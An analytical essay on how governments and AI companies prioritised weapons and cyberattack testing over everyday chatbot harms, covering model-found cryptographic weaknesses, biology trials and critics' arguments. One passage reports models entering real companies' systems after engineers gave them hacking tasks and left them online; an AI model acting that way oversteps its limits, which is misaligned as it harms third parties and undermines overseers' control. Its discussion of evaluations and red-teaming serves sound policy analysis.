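In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a piece of data, and a new way to attack a simplified version of the encryption method AES. The full version of AES protects a large share of the world's data, but neither finding affected any system in use.

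On 5 December, the company and OpenAI announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and in the announcement they did not name the affected methods or explain how the attacks worked. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that no sudden collapse was coming.

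Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, but the companies are not the only ones to say they exist. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned methods in current use. The companies' plans also suggest that they take the discovery seriously. Both had expected to take several years to move their systems to the newer standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

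This discovery goes beyond what most policymakers had in mind in 2023, when their lists covered finding and exploiting flaws in software. A company can repair a faulty program in days, but a weakness in the mathematics affects everyone who uses the method, and they all have to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI said that one reason for testing their models on cryptography was to give defenders early warning, and in this case defenders appear to have gained some time to act.

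### Comparing the two records

| | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in early 2023 | GPT-4 shortened research, but many answers were vague or wrong | GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at several hacking tasks |
| What models can do by late 2026 | Beat the median expert at some computer-based tasks | Find unknown flaws in major browsers and turn them into attacks |
| Most realistic test | No significant difference between novices with and without chatbots | Models entered real companies' systems |
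| Use outside tests | Five cases that could have supported weapons work | Attacks by state-level groups |

The evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, partly because researchers can test more of a cyberattack safely. An evaluator can let a model carry out a whole cyberattack on a copy of the target, while biologists have to use harmless viruses, test the steps separately, or grade written plans. The public evidence might therefore look much as it does now even if models were about to make biological attacks much easier.

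The lack of an AI-assisted biological attack is not very informative either. Such attacks were extremely rare before chatbots, so three years without one would be likely even if the risk had doubled. The safeguards that companies added in 2025 may also have stopped someone. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are so common that any help from AI should show up quickly.

Neither the biology record nor the cyber record contains a catastrophe of the size that companies described in their frameworks. Harm has been observed in cyber, but on a smaller scale. For biology, the argument still depends on how bad the worst case would be.

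### Can later evidence vindicate an earlier choice?

Whether officials were right to put weapons and cyberattacks first in 2023 depends on what they knew then, so what Mythos did in 2026 does not change the answer. Similarly, a family that insures its house has not made a mistake if the house never burns down. People who know how events turned out also tend to overestimate how predictable they were.

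Later evidence can still test the forecasts, the clearest of which was Amodei's. In July 2023 he said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years models would supply all the missing steps towards a biological weapon. That period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. The laboratory trial took place at the start of the period and did not find that models could do this, at least for novices. Two months after the period ended, Anthropic judged that its newest models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. This is roughly the direction Amodei predicted, but the judgement is his own company's, and such help falls short of supplying every step. A forecast of a "substantial risk" is also hard to refute, because the risk could have been real even if the event never happened.

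Amodei gave the senators no similar timetable for cyberattacks, so there is less to check. The general expectation was right. It turned out better than the weapons prediction despite having less evidence behind it, so it would be odd to credit the decision-makers of 2023 with careful use of evidence. They may have reasoned well from general principles or been lucky, and two predictions are too few to tell which.

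The original choice also ranked weapons and cyberattacks above other risks, such as discrimination or manipulation. Vindicating it would require evidence that weapons and cyberattacks turned out to be worse than those risks, and better evidence that models can hack does not show this.

### Did the testing produce the evidence?

Companies and governments have spent much more on some risks than on others since 2023, and people who search harder usually find more. The AI Security Institute has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, making its tests harder as the models improved, so it can show a trend over several years. Nobody can show such a trend for a risk that wasn't measured in 2023, even if that risk has grown.

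Testing affected each piece of evidence differently. The cryptographic weaknesses already existed, and testing only revealed them. The rise in reported software flaws reflects both a better model and much more searching, and Epoch AI could not fully separate the two. The break-ins are the hardest to interpret because the tests helped cause them. Engineers had given the models hacking tasks and, in Anthropic's cases, had also mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The break-ins show what models can do in those conditions, but not how often they would attack anyone in ordinary use.

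Still, heavy testing does not always make a danger look bigger. Some of the field's most expensive human trials have been in biology, and RAND, OpenAI and Hong and colleagues all reported no significant effect on their main measures. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the laboratory trial. Companies and security specialists who wanted only to confirm their fears would probably not have chosen these experiments.

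Missing methods do not fully explain the lack of equally prominent evidence on other risks. Hong and colleagues point to randomised trials of how AI affects education, software development and political persuasion. Researchers could run more such trials on social harms, and some would probably also find nothing significant. Until they run them, differences in the evidence for each risk will partly reflect how much researchers have studied it.

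## What do defenders and critics of the focus argue?

Even if researchers had studied every AI risk equally well, people would still disagree about which to test for first, because they weigh rare disasters against common injuries differently. Defenders usually argue that weapons and cyberattacks deserve to come first, while critics often address a different question, how those subjects came first, and point to company interests or the habits of security agencies. Both sides can be right, because the focus could be justified even if those interests or habits led to it.

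### Severity

The main argument for the focus is about the worst case:

1. How much a risk matters depends on how likely the harm is and how many people it would hurt.
2. A pandemic could kill millions of people, far more than everyday chatbot harms are likely to.
3. AI makes a deliberate pandemic more likely, by an amount too large to ignore.
4. Testing helps developers and governments reduce that amount.

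Nobody has measured how much more likely AI makes such an attack, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Suppose that bad advice from chatbots kills 1,000 people a year, and that an AI-assisted pandemic would kill 10 million. The expected deaths are equal when the annual probability of the pandemic is:

1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01%

These numbers are made up. But someone who puts the probability at 0.1% should worry about the pandemic ten times as much as about the bad advice, and someone who puts it at 0.0001% should worry one-hundredth as much. No existing study can show which estimate is right. The laboratory trials measured whether novices could finish a task but could not measure how many people want to start a pandemic.

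Warnings from companies do not establish how likely a large attack is. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's warning that such an attack could kill or injure millions of people. He called the risk "serious", which could mean almost any probability. Anthropic has said that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, "the evidence is no longer certain", according to a story carried by WDBO. Even the suspicious cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are hard to count as attempted attacks. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company's statement that it does "not assert that they intended harm", referring to the scientists involved.

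The severity argument is weaker for cyberattacks. Most cause financial losses rather than deaths, so the case for testing models' hacking skills depends more on how often attacks happen and how quickly models are improving.

Critics also question whether adding up expected deaths is the right method. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm, which engineers now call societal risk (the probability of an event that kills many people) and individual risk (one person's chance of dying in a given year). He thought that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to societal risk, while democracies use a mix of both. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have chosen the autocratic weighting, and that the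 public and its representatives should make that choice instead.

The choice of scale makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. The average person's annual risk of dying in it is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Starr proposed a ten times higher upper limit for nuclear power, one in 10,000. If governments looked only at individual risk, they would have to call this pandemic tolerable, and hardly anyone would agree. Starr's distinction is therefore a good reason to give everyday harms more weight than a simple count of expected deaths would, but not to stop testing for pandemic risks. Khlaaf and West's complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable is stronger, because no legislature has yet voted on that question for chatbots.

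### Dean Ball's defence of government testing

In early 2025 the new Trump administration suggested that agencies consider firing recently hired staff, a group that included nearly everyone at the American AI Safety Institute. Dean Ball, a critic of much AI regulation, defended the institute in *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He argued that protecting people from physical dangers such as biological attacks is a basic function of government, and that without this protection there would be "little point in going through the trouble of having a government". He also argued that it would be wasteful to destroy the institute and then have to rebuild it, because models were beginning to show dangerous abilities and the institute had skilled staff, testing agreements with developers and no power to regulate anyone.

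Ball's evidence was the companies' own warnings. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic expected that its next model might need stronger safeguards. Ball said that anyone who called this science fiction had to explain why the companies were wrong or lying. That puts too much of the burden on sceptics, since a company can be honestly mistaken about its own product, and the later trial with novices gave some reason to think these companies were mistaken. But Ball's conclusion still holds, because officials who cannot tell whether to believe a company's warning have more reason to run their own tests.

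He defended having these tests, but not giving them top priority. He thought evaluators "focus overmuch" on a few catastrophic risks, and he wanted the institute to help others develop tests for ordinary uses, such as whether a hospital could trust a model to update patients' records. But he wanted to keep bias and misinformation out of "AI safety", because he thought the Biden administration's definition was too broad to put into practice and had made the subject divisive.

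However, AI can also cause physical danger outside weapons and cyberattacks. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager endangers someone's life, and so might a model that makes mistakes in hospital records. Ball's principle supports government tests for these harms as well as for pathogens.

### Division of labour

Some defenders accept that everyday harms are serious but think other people should deal with them. Courts, regulators and companies' product teams already handle discrimination, invasions of privacy and harm to children. Hardly anyone outside a small team of specialist testers can test a model's knowledge of weapons before release, so these defenders argue that the team should spend its time on that.

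There is considerable evidence that others are working on everyday harms. In August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT under the stricter tier of the EU's online safety law, which requires OpenAI to remove illegal content or risk fines, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists changes made by companion chatbot companies. For example, Character.AI restricted open-ended chat with its AI companions, and Nomi improved its detection of child sexual abuse material and self-harm. OpenAI uses an automated system to check content for harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual material involving minors.

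But a team or a regulator can exist without doing its job well. In September 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported 20 harmful ChatGPT responses from an account registered to a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply in two weeks, which did not identify the report it was about. The researchers used only one account, and OpenAI may have acted on some of the reports without replying, but this is still a poor result for a system that is supposed to make earlier testing less necessary.

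The division-of-labour argument is also weak because regulators and courts mostly act after a product has reached the public, whereas government institutes often see a model before release. Defenders who rely on this argument should be able to say who tests for each everyday harm before release, and for discrimination it is usually only the developer. The argument also applies to weapons to some extent, since biological attacks and hacking are already crimes that police and intelligence agencies work to prevent. A pandemic is different because punishing the culprit afterwards would do very little good, but that defence depends on the severity of the harm again.

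### Irreversibility

A company can change or switch off a faulty model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. If the company has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, it cannot recall the copies, and people who have them can try to remove the safeguards. Defenders conclude that developers must look for the most dangerous abilities before release.

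In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why even a careful developer could get this wrong. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. They point out that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A developer that had published the weights after seeing the 5% result could not have withdrawn them after seeing the later ones. Because release is irreversible, developers have a strong reason to test beforehand, but also a reason to distrust a reassuring result.

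Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that keeping weights secret protects national security at all. They say an attacker can extract training data and parameters by sending a model questions and studying its answers. This is a real weakness, but one of the studies they cite recovered only part of a commercial model, which would be much less useful to an attacker than a complete copy.

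The argument that open models cannot be recalled also gives less support for prioritising weapons than its supporters suggest. A developer cannot recall an open image model that produces sexual images of children, either. This is a reason to test open models for every serious harm before release, but it justifies putting weapons first only if they cause much greater harm. The argument is also weaker for closed models, which include the strongest ones.

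### AI Now's criticism from safety engineering

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, has made the most detailed case against capability testing. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was a safety engineer in aviation and other high-risk industries before joining OpenAI. In an interview with Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she said AI companies were "reinventing safety".

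In the older method, as Khlaaf and West explain it, engineers start with a particular use, such as shutting down a reactor. Regulators and elected representatives decide how much risk the public will accept in that use. The engineers then gather evidence that the system stays within that limit and set it out in a structured argument called a safety case. One common standard expresses the limits as grades. The strictest grade allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows at most one failure in ten.

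Frontier safety frameworks borrow terms from safety engineering without setting the limits those terms assume. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind describes a safety case as a way to set a target, when engineers use one to show that a system meets an existing target. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in computer security means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for almost any search for harmful answers. Khlaaf and West also contrast general tests of AI models with aviation, where regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard test for vehicles in general.

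The complaint about vocabulary is fair, and it matters if an official hears "safety case" and assumes that a model has met the standards of a nuclear plant. But it is a weaker objection to the weapons tests themselves. Engineering grades are based on failures, and a model that gives a terrorist correct instructions has not failed in that sense. Nobody could calculate a meaningful failure rate for it without knowing how many terrorists would ask. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that systematic capability tests can be constructive, but they object to using such tests as a substitute for checking whether a system is safe in a specific role.

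AI Now's other main complaint is about what the tests leave out. In 2024 Khlaaf and her co-authors argued that policymakers had fixated on the risk that AI could help terrorists build CBRN weapons, and had neglected armies' use of AI for surveillance and choosing targets. They were especially worried about personal information in commercial models' training data, which an army or its enemies could use to find and track people.

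This complaint has become much more pressing since then. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran, and that the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support. Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a language model that confused a payment with a payload while translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military. The mistake put people on a list of targets before someone caught it. A test for weapons knowledge would not find this problem, because the user is authorised, the request is legitimate, and the danger comes from a wrong answer rather than a right one.

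A developer could reply that armies are responsible for testing what they buy, and that only they can recreate the conditions in which soldiers use it. That is reasonable if armies do the testing. But Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had halved its office for operational testing, and Shoker and Dorsey report that its centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. In an AI Now statement, Khlaaf also warned that Britain's renamed institute might give military systems "a clean chit before they are ready".

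Later developments have weakened parts of AI Now's case. In its 2024 paper, AI Now called the CBRN danger hypothetical and said that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Models have since found and exploited previously unknown security flaws. This does not make them reliable at identifying military targets, which is a separate skill.

Investigators would confirm AI Now's criticism if they traced a wrongful strike to an error by a model that had passed all its developer's release tests. Khlaaf herself says it is still unclear whether AI was to blame for the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The criticism would be largely refuted if scores on general tests predicted models' error rates under battlefield conditions, or if armies published adequate tests of their own.

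### Does the focus suit the companies?

Some critics argue that AI companies, which helped to write the early lists of risks, steered governments towards future misuse by other people and away from harm that their products were already causing. Weapons tests are about what a criminal might do with a model, and the developer appears as the one preventing it. A bad result on a test of how the company's own chatbot treats lonely teenagers could turn up in a lawsuit.

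Critics already had this suspicion when the policies were new. In October 2023, Lazzaro quoted Politico on their fear that attention to long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". She also noted that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. Shoker and Dorsey see the same pattern in recent legislation. They say that bills such as one in Illinois build on the voluntary commitments the companies made under Biden, and ask who is left out when lawmakers follow the companies' own list of risks.

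Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to the related accusation that companies talk about human extinction to promote their products, distract from present harms or keep out competitors. He notes that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and widespread. But it concerns extinction, not the choice of tests, and people who sincerely fear extinction can still prefer the tests that burden their employer least.

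Those tests have turned out to be commercially costly, however, because their results on weapons and cyber led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict what paying customers can do with their best models. Companies may not have foreseen this in 2023. Time magazine suggests that their work on weapons risks was probably driven by "both genuine concern and the risk of legal liability". If so, the companies acted partly out of self-interest, but critics should welcome that, since fear of being sued is supposed to make companies careful.

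Internal documents could settle much of the dispute over why the focus arose. Company emails or early drafts from 2023 would confirm the criticism if they showed executives promoting weapons testing as a way to avoid rules on privacy, copyright or children. Records of officials turning down companies' requests for binding tests on everyday harms would refute it. Judging whether the focus is right would still require estimating the risk from biological weapons and comparing it with the alternatives.

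### Attention and the harms seen in use

Critics of the focus on weapons argue that testers' time and officials' attention are limited, and that too much of both goes to attacks that have not happened. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own data suggested in October 2025 that over a million ChatGPT users a week expressed suicidal thoughts, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar point to an audience that was thinking about superhuman AI. Her speech, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", raised immediate risks such as addiction to chatbots. When a listener objected that everyone already knew about these, she answered, "I don't really see these discussions", according to Futurism.

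The harmful requests people make are very different from the ones frontier evaluations test. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) drew harmful prompts from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Of the 60 it added to reflect what users naturally ask, 44 concerned hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation. None concerned weapons of mass destruction or the abuse of code tools, the category closest to hacking. The paper limited the number of prompts from each category, so the sample does not give exact proportions, and the original collection was probably even more lopsided. *MinorBench* (2025) found a similar pattern among schoolchildren, whose 26,525 prompts to a teaching chatbot included a significant number of questions about sexual content and some about illegal acts, including how to build a bomb.

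A defender can accept all of this. Nobody expects many users to ask about nerve agents, but one competent attacker could do more damage than thousands of people writing abusive messages. A count of requests measures how common a harm is, so it doesn't address the severity argument, which is about harms that are rare by definition.

Serious misuse also differs from ordinary misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that they "aren't typical". It spends 37 pages on cyber operations, 40 on influence operations, 30 on surveillance and 10 on biology. The complaint that testers ignore real harms is therefore weak for cyberattacks, which are common and heavily tested. It is much stronger for surveillance and political manipulation, which real attackers use AI for but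 most developers' frameworks leave out.

The critics also need to show that weapons testing takes resources from other work, and the evidence on this is mixed. Britain's institute stopped working on bias altogether when it turned to security. But Anthropic's system cards devoted more pages to everyday harms in 2026 than in 2025, even as the sections on severe risks grew. Budgets and staff numbers would be much better evidence than page counts, because they could show whether companies moved people from child safety or discrimination to biology, or expanded all these teams together.

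Better figures on actual harm would also help. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 but did not say how many it banned for each type of harm. It could probably work this out, because its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes separate automated monitors for specific types of harm. An article from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that developers should publish such figures, and that AI can do much of the sorting, although people would still have to judge the difficult cases.
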